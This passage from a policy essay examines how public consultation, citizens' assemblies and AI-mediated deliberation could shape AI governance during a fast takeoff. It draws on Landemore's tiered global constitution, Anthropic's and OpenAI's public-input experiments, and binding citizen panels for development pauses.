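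Each tier can amend or replace what the previous one produced. If time runs out early, the world at least has the first draft. Landemore also wants the first tier to report results by region, because she expects regions to disagree, with the West emphasizing personal privacy and Africa and India more interested in development.

Even the first tier would be too slow if it began at the start of a three-month takeoff. If it instead began in January 2027 and a takeoff started in May 2028, the draft would probably be ready and the online deliberation might be finished, but the assemblies would still be meeting.

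Landemore also criticises the forecasts that make her proposal seem urgent. She argues that *AI 2027* treats the public as a population for elites to protect, and that "Europe 2031" treats it as an audience for elites to mobilise. In both, a few people decide for everyone else. She makes the same complaint about a July 2026 statement, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentioned society only as the beneficiary.

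The criticism is accurate as a description, but *AI 2027* is a forecast, and predicting that the public will be left out doesn't necessarily mean favouring it. The criticism applies better to *AI 2040*, which recommends the events it describes and still gives citizens no formal part in deciding which AI research to ban. The idea of a global constitution came from Michiel Bakker, who raised it at a meeting in March. Bakker co-wrote "Europe 2031" and is one of the people Landemore criticises.

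### Principles from a thousand Americans

Several companies have already tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 adults who had already heard of generative AI and who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

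The researchers then used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, they multiplied the two groups' agreement rates and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.48 and fail, even though almost four in five participants agreed with it. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and pass.

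The resulting constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and about half overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, including disability. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

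The experiment did slightly change a company's decision. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company gave its next generation of models one principle from the exercise, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic has not repeated the process for the constitution it published in January 2026. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote that constitution, with input from Claude and some outside experts. Those experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

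### OpenAI's grants and what followed

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants in May 2023 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one winning team's process produced guidelines that over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents each supported, even on vaccines. But many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the results of a consultation held a year before a takeoff might not match what people want once it begins.

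The grants led to a new team at OpenAI, which ran its own study, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. Researchers compared those rankings with the ones an AI model produced by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

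OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. This experiment also changed a company's decisions, but it did so 27 months after OpenAI announced the grants. Landemore, who advised the original programme, thinks it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

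### Larger groups and AI mediators

Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022 it organised a forum with Stanford University in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in its virtual reality service. More than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums on how AI chatbots should treat users' data and cultural differences. Landemore takes these forums as proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale, but she cites no decision that Meta changed because of them.

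Anthropic has reached many more people, much faster. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a week in December 2025 when a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Other copies of Claude then sorted the answers into categories. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help to do better at work. Anthropic published the results in March 2026, about three months after the interviews.

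Participants in these interviews did not hear each other's arguments or vote, so this was not a deliberation. Anthropic says the results help shape how it builds Claude. It has planned further research because of the interviews, including a study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing, but has not named a decision about its models that the results changed.

AI can also help people agree. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote down an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose one with broad support. Members criticised it,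 and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This advantage is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But the same AI could mediate thousands of groups at once, while a human can mediate only one. The study did not change any company's decision, nor was it meant to, because its questions were about British public policy.

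Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes affected how chatbots treat their users. Neither company asked participants whether it should train its next model or let AI take over more of its research, the decisions that matter most in a takeoff.

### Who answers and who summarises

A consultation that reaches people through AI products will miss people who don't use them. Anthropic (2026) compared heavy users with the public in a survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population. About 6% used AI every day both at work and at home. These users were more likely to be young, male, urban and college-educated. They worried less about every harm the survey listed and were much less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted government involved, close to the 71% of the public who did. A consultation of heavy users could therefore reflect public opinion on regulation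 fairly well but understate support for a pause.

Landemore accepts that the first tier would be unrepresentative, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. This is a weak defence in a fast takeoff, because corrections that took generations would come long after the point of no return. Adding a random sample of people who don't use AI would be quicker, though OpenAI's grant teams had serious trouble recruiting people with little internet access.

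The AI that summarises the answers may also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The models also tended to understate moral differences between cultures. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions dropped, but the same few companies would control all the models. Publishing the raw answers, as Huang and colleagues did with their participants' statements and votes, would let outsiders check the summary with their own tools.

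*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes public constitutions but warns that they involve a kind of majority rule. The scoring method that Huang and colleagues used partly addresses this concern, because a statement needs support in both groups. But it protects only minorities large enough for the software to identify as a group. People with a rare disability or a small religion would be outvoted inside whichever group the software placed them in.

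Whoever runs a consultation can influence the result without falsifying anything. OpenAI chose the prompts that participants saw and didn't show them the final proposals. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that have more authority within the Model Spec. Anthropic's interviewer asked people about their hopes before their fears, which the company acknowledges may have made the answers more positive. Moderators of the 2023 experiment removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do so. An AI agent with an email account can, so a moderator today might have to let people vote on the proposal.

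Most Americans might be suspicious of a consultation run by AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% said they trusted those companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution listed. Independent experts had the highest, at 43%. Landemore wants the United Nations to run the final assembly, partly to keep the companies from controlling the process.

Outsiders can manipulate a consultation too. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. That was before anyone could easily generate millions of different, plausible opinions. Identity checks would keep out most invented people, but they would slow the consultation and exclude some real people. They also wouldn't stop a persuasive AI from changing what real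 people think just before they answer. Assemblies are safer from invented participants because the organisers meet the members, but a hundred known members are easier to lobby than the public at large.

### AI tools for legislatures, regulators and citizens

Public institutions could also use AI to do their work faster. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments find safe ways to bring AI into policymaking and prepare emergency plans for extreme AI progress. They also want citizens and civil society groups to have timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and challenge unlawful or harmful uses of it. For instance, a small nonprofit could have AI compare each new version of a developer's safety policy with the last, and a legislator could have it draft a bill in an afternoon.

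These are recommendations, and governments have been slow to adopt AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies and might be unable to respond to problems that AI causes. Some of the delay is sensible. An agency that handles tax records or military secrets has to test a system before trusting it, and an error in a law is harder to correct than one in an advertisement. But in a fast takeoff, taking a few months to approve a model would put an agency much further behind than it does today.

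AI would also save less time than one might expect from the amount of paperwork in government. If AI had cut the legislature's eleven weeks of work on New York's RAISE Act to one week and nothing else had changed, the law would still have taken almost 19 months, down from 21. Better drafting might have helped more in the negotiations over amendments, but it could not have made the governor ask for the bill sooner. Notice periods, recesses and court timetables stay the same length until somebody changes the rules that set them.

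AI is likely to help most with detection, where an inspector may have to read millions of lines of computing logs. But regulators would probably rent their AI from the companies they regulate, which could keep their best models for themselves. Governments could depend less on these companies by running open models on their own computers, though the inspectors' AI would be even further behind the companies' best models.

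### Who has to act on the answer

Faster consultation shortens only the part of a public response in which people decide what they want. Suppose a government needs twelve months to respond to a takeoff and spends three of them consulting the public. If AI cut the consultation to a week, the response would still take more than nine months, but in a one-year takeoff without warning the government would have only six months.

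Companies and governments also wouldn't have to obey the result. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. She admits that many countries violate the declaration every day. A norm that needs decades to take hold could matter in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the companies could finish building a superintelligence before they faced any consequences for ignoring it. The declaration also gained its weight among governments that expected to keep dealing with one another, while the owner of a superintelligence might not care about its own reputation.

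For now, companies that consult the public make the final decision themselves. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, but the company can rewrite it at any time. Public input can still change a model's instructions when a company finds the suggestion useful or at least harmless, as happened with the disability principle, but it is much less likely to make a company give up something it wants.

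A legislature could change this by making the answer binding. Eastern Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council chooses topics for assemblies drawn by lot, and the community's parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar standing panel could decide whether a developer may resume work after an automatic pause. Its members could learn the subject beforehand and meet within days, and AI could help them question the evidence and write up their reasons. A 60-day pause would give them several weeks to deliberate.

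The panel's leverage would depend on the law behind it. If the law kept the developer's research jobs switched off until the panel voted to restart them, the developer would have to persuade the panel. If the developer could resume after 60 days whatever the panel decided, the panel could still give its view, but the developer wouldn't need its agreement.
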